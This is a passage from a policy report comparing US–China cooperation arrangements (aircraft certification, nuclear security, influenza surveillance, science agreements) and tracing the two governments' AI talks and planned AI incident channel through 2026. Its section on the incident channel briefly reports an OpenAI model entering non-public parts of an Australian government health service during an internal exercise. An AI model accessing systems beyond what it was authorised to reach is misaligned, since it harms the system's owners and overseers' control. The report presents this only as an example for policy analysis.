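China's late return is harder to explain. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but the CAAC waited until December 2021. It had asked for design changes, new pilot training and clear conclusions from the crash investigations. The pandemic also made travel difficult, and the CAAC did not test-fly the redesigned plane until August 2021, after Boeing had flown one to Shanghai. These reasons could explain much of the first year of the delay.

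They explain less of the delay that followed. Chinese airlines carried no passengers on the MAX until January 2023, and Boeing did not resume deliveries to them until January 2024. Weak demand during the pandemic probably caused some of this delay, but Chinese passengers were flying again by 2023. The Chinese government may have wanted to use its purchases as a bargaining tool, though it never said so.

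### The crash of flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 China Eastern flight 5735, an older Boeing 737-800, dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed and built it can send a representative. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board arrived in China within two weeks, and the board's Washington laboratory helped recover the cockpit recording.

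Although official relations were poor, the investigators worked together because they had an international treaty to follow and each side had something the other needed. China had the wreckage and the recorders, while the Americans had the manufacturer's data and more experience with damaged recorders.

The cooperation did not extend to publishing the results. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to American officials, the flight data suggested someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the plane into its dive. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but China had still not released its findings as of November 2026, according to *House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026).

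China Eastern began flying the model again within a month, which suggests that Chinese investigators did not suspect a design fault. If a pilot was responsible, foreign airlines would still benefit from knowing the warning signs and how to prevent a repeat. The missing report also makes it harder for foreign regulators to trust the CAAC, since mutual acceptance depends on the home regulator reporting bad news.

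### Engines and orders in the trade war

In 2025 both governments openly used aviation as leverage in their trade dispute. In April the Chinese government reportedly told its airlines to stop taking delivery of Boeing jets. It allowed deliveries to resume in May, after the two countries agreed to reduce tariffs.

The United States then targeted the C919, COMAC's rival to the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. The plane's engines come from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. In late May, after China restricted exports of rare earths, the Commerce Department suspended licences for sales to COMAC, including sales of the engines. It lifted the suspension in early July as part of a wider trade truce.

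Both governments restricted new sales but did not restrict the exchange of safety information. The Commerce Department stopped COMAC from getting new engines for reasons unrelated to the engine's safety. A regulator that suspected a defect would have told airlines to inspect or stop using the engines they already had. Similarly, China's halt to deliveries did not stop its airlines from flying the hundreds of Boeing jets they already owned.

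Safety can be separated from bargaining here because passengers depend on regulators reporting defects, sharing accident data and assessing repairs, not on how many planes China orders. China agreed in May 2026 to buy 200 planes from Boeing, and on 23 November Trump said he thought it would buy another 250, according to AsiaOne's *Trump thinks China will buy another 250 Boeing airplanes* (2026). The German article *Boeing-Chef dämpft Erwartungen vor Trump-Xi-Treffen* notes that China has been carrying out the first purchase in stages. That gives China some leverage until the purchase is complete. Validation is more ambiguous because it is a real safety check that a government can also use to delay a competitor.

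### The C919 in late 2026

The C919 has carried passengers in China since May 2023 but still has no FAA type certificate, according to Ryan. The 2017 agreement has therefore not fulfilled the hopes for it. Lin Zhijie, a Chinese analyst, had said it raised Chinese regulation to the global standard and would help the C919 compete abroad (Mo, Caixin, *China, U.S. Agree on Standards for Aviation Design*). Richard Aboulafia, an American analyst, told the South China Morning Post that the agreement was more symbolic than concrete.

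The C919's lack of a US certificate does not by itself show that the United States is blocking the aircraft. Under the 2017 procedures, regulators normally validate a design only if it has demonstrated market interest in the importing country, and American airlines have shown little interest in the C919. Aboulafia thought COMAC's planes performed worse than existing models.

COMAC has made more progress in Europe. *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that European pilots were finishing their flight tests, although nobody could say when certification might follow. The head of the European regulator had estimated in April 2025 that certification would take three to six years. European approval would also help COMAC elsewhere. An executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that Western certification would improve the C919's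 prospects (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*).

China can also sell to countries willing to rely on the CAAC. The C919 was due to start its first scheduled international service in August 2026, according to China Daily's *C919 prepares for 1st regular intl flight* (2026). Yicai's *民航局副局长胡振江会见马来西亚交通部部长* (2026) reports that the Chinese and Malaysian regulators signed a memorandum on aviation safety that September. If enough regulators accept Chinese findings, COMAC will need the FAA less.

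On 19 November 2026 the House Select Committee on China recommended that the FAA stop certifying aircraft manufactured in China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies*, 2026). The FAA has not adopted the proposal. Chinese experts accused the politicians behind it of politicising normal technical cooperation (Chu, *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification*, 2026).

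The committee's best safety argument is that the report on flight 5735 is missing. This gives the FAA a reason to ask the CAAC harder questions, but a ban would leave the FAA no occasion to ask them. Most of the committee's other concerns, such as subsidies and the military use of American technology, have little to do with whether a particular aircraft is safe. The committee also found that if the United States acted alone in restricting aerospace technology, American companies would lose business and other Western suppliers would replace them.

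Little is publicly known about current contact between the FAA and the CAAC. Yicai's *中国民航局副局长胡振江会见霍尼韦尔航空航天商业售后市场全球总裁* (2026) reports that the CAAC's deputy head met a senior executive of the American aerospace company Honeywell in June, but no high-level meeting between the two regulators seems to have been reported in 2026. Their engineers may still be in regular contact, since exchanges of defect reports rarely make the news. The FAA also continues to publish lists and instructions for American companies seeking Chinese approval.

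### How much commerce explains

Both countries had commercial reasons to maintain contact between their aviation regulators. Boeing wanted to sell to China, which bought few airliners in the early 2000s but was the world's largest buyer in 2015. China wanted American aircraft, and later American engines and recognition for its own planes. Large companies on both sides would lose money if contact ended, which was not true of contact between the weapons laboratories.

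This explanation fits the period before 2017 well. China accepted American designs for 26 years while getting very little recognition in return, presumably because its airlines needed the planes. It also helps explain why both governments backed down quickly in 2025, when each could immediately damage the other's aircraft industry.

But commerce also gave the governments something to threaten, and companies that wanted cooperation could not prevent the 2025 suspensions. Commercial interest also did not persuade the FAA to approve the ARJ21. American manufacturers had as much reason to want full mutual acceptance in 2007 as in 2017.

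The planes already in service may be a more lasting reason for contact than the hope of new sales. Huang wrote in 2019 that American aircraft made up about half of China's fleet. Chinese airlines will fly many of them for another twenty years, and their regulator, the CAAC, will need American information about cracks, faulty parts and approved repairs even if China never buys another Boeing. American airlines do not fly Chinese airliners, so the United States has no comparable need for the CAAC, and the CAAC has more to lose if contact ends.

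## Which arrangements survived political tension, and why

Just as the CAAC continues to need American safety information, vaccine makers continue to need current information about influenza viruses, because the viruses change. Joint surveillance has been critical to improving the seasonal flu vaccine, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Of the seven arrangements in the table, only disease surveillance and aircraft approval still have an official joint component.

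| Arrangement and purpose | Who ran it | Who paid | Sensitivity | Main shock | Capability left | Contact left | Official joint work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory exchange, to guard and account for nuclear material | Weapons laboratories of both countries | Each side paid its own costs | High | Cox Report, 1999 | Some at civilian sites, unknown at weapons sites | None | None |
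| Nuclear security centre, to train guards and inspectors | SNSTC | China 65%, US 35% | Moderate | Worsening relations, no clear date | Yes | Yes, through track II | None |
| Reactor conversions, to replace weapons-grade fuel | Laboratories of both countries, with the IAEA | China, US and IAEA | Moderate | Unclear | Yes, in the converted reactors | Unclear | Slowed or stopped |
| Disease surveillance, to detect influenza and other outbreaks | The two disease control agencies | Mostly China | Low | Staff cuts before 2020, then the pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes, but smaller |
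| Work with the Wuhan institute, for biosafety and virus research | A Texas university, an American nonprofit and the institute | US government for the research, unclear for the training | Low, then high after the outbreak | COVID-19 | Trained staff, but no outside check | Little or none | None |
| Tianjin guidelines, to set principles for scientists | Universities and science academies | Unclear | Very low | Dispute over the origin of COVID-19 | A text, with little evidence of use | Unclear since 2021 | Never had any |
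| Aircraft approvals, to avoid repeating safety tests | FAA and CAAC | Each regulator, with fees from manufacturers | Moderate | 737 MAX grounding and trade war | Yes | Probably | Yes, but of little use to Chinese airliners |

China kept most of what it built or learned. Contact between experts lasted in fewer cases, and official joint work in fewer still. An explanation can therefore fit one of the last three columns but not another.

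### Commerce and continuing need

The explanation that arrangements survived because both sides had a commercial interest in them fits aviation best. It does not fit nuclear power, where the American government restricted trade in 2018 even though American companies and their Chinese partners wanted it.

Commerce had been more useful earlier. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to Pan, the American government then made stronger Chinese export controls a condition for letting American companies into China's nuclear market. The prospect of reactor sales helped build China's export control capability, but twenty years later it could not protect the joint work.

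Companies can also turn against cooperation. From 2009 the two governments ran a Clean Energy Research Center with more than 1,000 participants from universities, laboratories and industry. Officials on both sides praised it. But some American companies complained that it ignored the risk of sharing basic intellectual property and helped Chinese competitors in fields such as electric vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Boeing had no sizable Chinese competitor in the 1990s, so it had little to fear from a better Chinese regulator. American AI companies already have strong Chinese competitors, so their position is more like that of the companies that complained about the center.

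A continuing need for the other side's information explains which arrangements survived better than the hope of sales does, because it accounts for disease surveillance, where commerce hardly matters, as well as aviation. By contrast, once the nuclear training centre opened, the United States had no continuing need for anything from it. Wuhan is the obvious exception. American officials needed Chinese information most in early 2020, but the people who had it would gain nothing by sharing it and could get into trouble.

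### A domestic owner

Chinese agencies took charge of the training centre and the influenza network from early on, and both kept running when American involvement shrank. In the American programme to secure Russian nuclear sites, by contrast, the United States financed much of the equipment and inspected the results. At the Stanley Foundation's 2014 meeting, one participant observed that Russians took "sustainability" to mean repairs and spare parts paid for by the United States. Americans meant the procedures and trained people that keep a system working.

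Owning the means to convert a reactor does not guarantee that a country will treat the conversion as urgent. China had everything it needed to convert the reactor at Shenzhen University, but had not done so by June 2020.

A domestic owner also does not keep the other country involved. Before the 2018 restrictions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the Oak Ridge laboratory on molten-salt reactors, which use liquid salt instead of solid fuel rods or water coolant. In November 2025 the academy announced that its prototype had converted thorium into uranium, which could greatly extend the supply of nuclear fuel. The Chinese programme had continued, but American scientists could no longer follow it closely.

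### Scope and secrecy

Diplomats often recommend starting with a narrow technical subject, which can help but does not always protect an arrangement from political tension. The aircraft procedures support the advice, because they set out in detail what each regulator may examine and exclude everything else. The weapons laboratories' exchange collapsed even after American officials cut it down to a few permitted subjects. Those limits restricted what the scientists could reveal, but critics in Congress objected to weapons scientists meeting at all.

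Low secrecy is at best a partial explanation for which arrangements survived. The training centre holds few secrets, and it has kept its courses and foreign visitors. But the Galveston laboratory's courses were just as ordinary, and its relationship with Wuhan did not last. Staff illness records and lists of bat samples were routine paperwork until the outbreak made them possible evidence. People planning a joint project cannot know how sensitive an accident might make information that seems routine today.

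Even influenza cooperation has had problems. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that China has at times withheld virus strains needed for American vaccines. Yet China shared H7N9 quickly in 2013, which suggests that its openness depended on the occasion. High secrecy may better predict which arrangements broke down, but the evidence is a single case, the one arrangement in the table that involved weapons scientists, which lost both contact and joint work.

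### Other countries in the room

International rules can keep rivals' experts working together, as they did after the crash of flight 5735. The reactor conversions also benefited from other participants. Ghana and Nigeria asked for help with their reactors, so American and Chinese officials could present the work as a service to Africa and the IAEA rather than a favour to each other.

The same programme shows the weakness of this approach. The IAEA remained available after the Nigerian conversion, but that did not make it easier for American laboratories to work in Iran or Syria. A third country helps only if both rivals can deal with it. An international body can also lose a member, as the WHO did when the United States withdrew.

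For AI, the United States and China could disagree over which international body to work through. The Sandia laboratory paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists disagreement over the role of the United Nations among the obstacles to cooperation. Camp and Bachman suggest that the United States work with Britain and Japan if talks with China fail. That might produce good rules, but American officials would learn little about Chinese systems from it.

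### The 1979 science agreement

A legal basis might protect cooperation when leaders or the political mood change. The crash investigators could rely on a treaty, but most American and Chinese government scientists have had only the Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations.

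The agreement is not a treaty requiring Senate approval, and it does not oblige anyone to do research. It sets general terms for matters such as exchanging scientists and publishing results. Agencies write their own agreements under it. The Congressional Research Service estimates there are about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 further sub-agreements, covering subjects from farming to nuclear safety. Pan traces much of the nuclear cooperation to this framework.

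For decades the two governments usually renewed the US–China science and technology agreement for five years at a time. When it was about to expire in August 2023, they could agree only on two six-month extensions. The second ran out on 27 August 2024, and no agreement was in force until 13 December, when they signed a protocol for another five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gives the starting date as 27 August, so the extension covers the gap retroactively and should run until August 2029.

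The renewed agreement is much narrower:

- It covers only work between the two governments. CSIS explains that earlier versions also encouraged cooperation between universities, and that the Chinese government had read them as support for scientific ties in general.
- It covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, as McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.
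- American agencies must clear technological projects within their own government first, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary from a blog on Chinese intellectual property law.

The negotiators also added a provision that neither government should arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them from leaving, and an annex on sharing data on equal terms. CSIS says the United States asked for these changes because American scholars worried about their safety during fieldwork and found Chinese data increasingly hard to get.

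The exclusion of AI matters most for the future, because the two governments' oldest framework for joint research is now poorly suited to joint work on AI safety. Officials would probably not want to approve a project based on the legal argument that testing a model for dangerous behaviour is different from developing one, particularly given the risk of capability spillover.

The renewal was unpopular with Republicans. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration", according to Semafor's *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations*. The Trump administration nevertheless seems to have left the agreement alone. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN described it in *Shifting tech landscape* as a continuing framework covering subjects including public health, environmental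 science and disaster prevention.

A framework can remain in force while very little happens under it. China IPR noted press reports in April 2025 that the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements. CSIS described cooperation between the governments as highly constrained, and *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) described a historic low in scientific collaboration in July 2026. That month the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American basic research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

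### The NASA restriction

American law has been much more effective at stopping cooperation. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money to plan or carry out bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company. NASA can get an exception only with specific authorisation from Congress and the FBI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026). Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* warns the university's researchers that the ban applies even when no money passes between the partners.

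The amendment also covers the White House science office, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. That office is the American agency in charge of the 1979 agreement, so since 2011 Congress has restricted the people who are supposed to organise scientific cooperation with China.

The amendment is part of the laws that fund NASA, so it lasts only if Congress keeps including it. Congress has done so under presidents of both parties, most recently in January 2026. Keeping it is probably fairly easy, because members who support the ban can copy last year's text, while anyone who wants to remove it has to defend working with China. The science agreement is harder to maintain because officials in both countries have to agree to renew it, and then agencies have to find money and approve projects before scientists can start work.

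The Wolf Amendment restricts "bilateral" cooperation, which leaves room for some contact. In 2013 NASA officials barred Chinese nationals from an astronomy conference, and some American scientists boycotted it in protest. The encyclopedia article *Wolf Amendment* reports that NASA reversed the ban after Wolf wrote to the agency to point out that his amendment did not cover multilateral meetings. NASA also worked with China during the Chang'e 4 mission to the far side of the Moon in 2019.

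American and Chinese scientists have worked together more than Congress intended. In May 2026 the House committee identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have broken the law because their American authors had worked with Chinese colleagues. The committee saw this as a failure of enforcement. The publications also suggest that fifteen years of prohibition had kept the agencies apart without ending contact between researchers.

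The ban on bilateral work with China may soon apply far beyond space. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office and more than 40 agencies proposed federal grant rules that would extend the limits to all federal assistance programmes (Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026)). The law firm Dorsey calls the proposal an expansion of the Wolf Amendment. Congress blocked the rule in September, but only until 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association that opposes the rule. If it takes effect, an American university could need special permission to use a federal grant for joint AI safety research with a Chinese university.

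### What the Russian comparison adds

The Stanley Foundation's participants compared American nuclear security work in China with the much larger programme in Russia. They concluded that trust and personal relationships between experts are essential, and that strong support from political leaders helps maintain momentum. Regular contact between engineers is also central to Ding's theory.

The Russian programme had both advantages for years, and it also had a legal agreement. When that agreement expired in 2013, the governments replaced it with a more limited one that left out the Russian defence ministry, so all cooperation on guarding warheads ended. Officials then spent months renegotiating access and rewriting contracts, while Russian leaders grew more hostile to cooperation. After the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, Russia's state nuclear company said it did not intend to sign agreements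 for more work.

This shows that the conditions for sharing a technique between rivals differ from the conditions for keeping a programme going. Ding set out to explain the first, so this does not refute him. The engineers knew each other well enough to exchange complex safety methods, but their relationships could not replace an expired agreement. In China, too, the friendship between Hecker and Hu Side was not enough to restart the laboratory exchange.

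The participants disagreed about publicity. One thought cooperation should sometimes "fly below the radar" of political leaders, but another replied that this was no longer possible with Russia. The Chinese cases support the second view. Few people outside the laboratories had heard of the visits to Lop Nur or the memorandum between Galveston and Wuhan, and when critics found out about them, the lack of publicity looked like an attempt to hide them.

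Camp and Bachman recommend including more technical experts in unofficial talks on AI and giving the national laboratories a key role. Their advice makes sense if the aim is to pass on tacit knowledge, and Sandia's part in building the training centre shows that a weapons laboratory can do useful work with China. But involving Sandia would also bring political risk. The 1990s exchange suffered because its American members worked at places that design nuclear weapons. A university or a standards institute would attract less suspicion.

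### How much seven cases can prove

Seven arrangements between the same two governments are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. The training centre and the reactor conversions worked with the same Chinese agency and several of the same American laboratories, both faced the 2018 restrictions, and the pandemic affected all seven arrangements at the same time.

The sample is also biased towards projects that left plenty of records because they produced a building, a network of laboratories or a scandal. One-off workshops are easily forgotten. Americans, or officials defending their own programmes, wrote most of the detailed accounts. Chinese participants may remember different successes and blame different people for the failures.

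Several possible causes of survival also tend to occur together. The influenza network involved little secrecy, had a narrow purpose, belonged to a Chinese agency and produced information that both countries needed. Any of these might explain why it lasted. There is no similar network that lacks only one of these features, so their effects can't be separated.

Changes within a single arrangement are somewhat better evidence, because more stays the same. The FAA and the CAAC made no progress on Chinese airliners until the FAA dropped its demand for a successful shadow certification, so the demand was very likely an obstacle. American negotiators narrowed the science agreement and then renewed it, which suggests a smaller scope made renewal easier to defend.

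The result also depends on how survival is measured. If the measure is capability, nearly every arrangement survived, which leaves little failure to explain. If it is official joint work, only two of the seven did. A condition can help an arrangement survive without guaranteeing it, so one counterexample does not show that the condition is useless. For instance, the weapons laboratories' exchange ended despite its narrow scope, but a broader exchange might have ended even sooner.

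## Government and expert talks on AI since 2023

The American and Chinese governments have not yet built anything together in AI that a crisis could disrupt. They have met several times and made a few promises, which outsiders know about mainly from readouts, the summaries each government publishes of its meetings. Readouts are selective, so it matters who confirms a promise. A commitment is awkward to disown once both governments have put it in writing, but a single official describing one on television may be partly reporting what they hoped to hear.

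### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In announcing the agreement, the US government linked the talks to the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese government listed them with other new or revived contacts, including those on drugs and between the two militaries.

American and Chinese officials held the talks once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department staff led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both signalled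 that they wanted to continue. Each side's readout also included a complaint that the other's did not: the Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Officials discussed a second round of talks when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, but they never held it. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed, according to both governments' readouts, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that countries should develop military AI prudently.

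The statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is still the clearest AI commitment the two governments share, but it is narrow. It covers the final decision to use a nuclear weapon and leaves out the radars, satellites and software used to detect an attack. A leader who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false alarm would not have violated it. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

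### Why the talks lapsed and came back

The first attempt at talks ended when the US administration changed; China did not cancel them. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one outgoing official recalls telling the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but finding little interest, because the new administration took a far more laissez-faire view of AI.

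The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that alarmed both American and Chinese officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those it already had in other areas.

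### The Beijing summit

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Bessent had already announced it on CNBC, saying, "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

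Bessent and Guo described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists, an aim concrete enough for engineers to discuss. Guo did not repeat that aim and spoke of making AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare.

This mismatch was typical of the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole meeting and found that the Americans advertised deals while the Chinese advertised a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which also fits the AI announcement. Neither government had said what the officials would do, so each could tell its public that it had got what it wanted.

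### New York and Washington

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during talks on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the subject in one sentence at the end, without detail. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later called the session the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

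Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time the two published accounts match closely. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight points of consensus. According to both, the governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for incidents.

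The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, as does the English version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In the later Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump speaks of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but officials must eventually agree on a definition of an incident.

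Trump's remarks that week made the agreement harder to interpret. On the morning of the summit, Roytburg reports, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI's development must always be under human control. Two days before the summit, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In July, China had launched its own AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A direct arrangement may be the only one both governments will accept for now.

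On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the US–China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking China's "competent department", without naming it (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026)).

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reports. China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

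On Monday 16 November, in the week of the leaders' meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive small circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Asked whether the agreement would affect the leaders' meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

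Trump and Xi met as planned on Thursday 19 November. In August 2022, by contrast, the Chinese government called off several sets of talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The November meeting is weak evidence that AI talks are now safe from disputes over chips, because both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce and so had reason to meet despite that week's tensions.

Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) is the full Chinese readout of a meeting between Xi and Trump. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI risks, partly to keep AI always under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only joint decision the readout records is to draw up an action plan for the US–China relationship as a whole. It contains no joint agreement on AI and does not mention military decisions.

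Bessent gave a different account the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted it among the trip's main achievements.

His wording changed within the same interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and then that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. These rules differ greatly in practice. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a rule on every decision would forbid them from leaving the task to software, while a rule on launching major operations would not affect them.

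Xi's sentence on human control is the closest match in the Chinese readout, but it is general, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own position. The leaders may have agreed on more in private that the Chinese government preferred not to publish, and Bessent may also have turned Xi's general principle into a specific promise. The public record does not settle this. China did publish the nuclear commitment in 2024, so its silence on the broader one is a reason for caution. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

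It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the leaders' meeting, and by early December neither seems to have reported a separate session. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were also expected to decide the future of the tariff truce.

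### What the incident channel still lacks

The idea of the AI incident channel is that each government tells the other quickly and directly when something serious goes wrong with one of its country's advanced models. If a model has broken into foreign computers, for example, the warning may persuade the other side that nobody ordered an attack.

The governments have not said what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes cites a case that shows why this is hard. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The case was serious because the system belonged to a foreign government, but it did no obvious damage and did not involve China. Without a written threshold, an official could reasonably decide that it was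 or was not an incident.

Ownership can also be unclear. Bessent described warnings about incidents involving a country's own models, but many Chinese companies let anyone download and alter theirs. If criminals in a third country modify a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank, the Chinese government may learn of the attack from the news. It is not obvious that China would be obliged to warn anyone.

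Nobody has announced who will answer a message. Berkowitz reports that it is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, and the governments have published nothing about what should happen after one. The recipient might want to ask which systems are affected, whether the model is still running and how to block it. The sender might refuse to answer, since a full answer could reveal how the model works or where its defences are weak. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told EconoTimes that the two countries could start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

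Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel without rules might even add to the confusion. Officials who expect a warning after every serious accident may take silence as a sign that an incident was deliberate, when the other government has only judged it below the threshold for a warning or has not heard about it yet.

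### What happened on earlier hotlines

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original link opened in 1963 and carried written messages. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanently staffed centres to exchange notifications. The AI channel so far has no defined trigger for notification and no permanent staff.

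American and Chinese officials have had phone links for decades, but the Chinese side has often not used them in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct line in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese side declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call with his counterpart.

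This has two common explanations. Chinese officers generally need approval to discuss a crisis with foreigners from political leaders, who may need time to decide on a position. Chinese strategists also suspect that reliable crisis lines make American forces bolder near China's coast, which is a military version of the worry that safety help encourages risk.

A written warning may avoid the first problem, because the sender needs permission to write but the recipient does not have to reply. China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but that test was planned, so officials had time to prepare the notice. An AI accident would be more embarrassing and leave less time, and the people who know most about it may still be trying to find out what happened.

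The military lines may also improve. The Chinese account of the September summit includes a promise, separate from the eight points, that the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Neither government has explained whether it would use the military lines or the AI incident channel to communicate about a failure in a military AI system.

### Who would do the work

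Analysts at the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, argue that government agencies lack the staff and authority to carry out what the leaders agree. The two governments' choice of negotiators gives this argument some support. Diplomats and national security staff conducted the Geneva talks. In 2026 the lead passed to Bessent and He, who also handle tariffs, investment and farm purchases. They can speak for their leaders, which matters in both systems, but a treasury does not test AI models, and its staff would struggle to judge a technical warning at short notice.

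Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research organisation in Beijing, was more hopeful after the Washington summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. That would improve on an arrangement that depends on two leaders getting along. By early December, however, the governments had not publicly named the working-level officials for AI.

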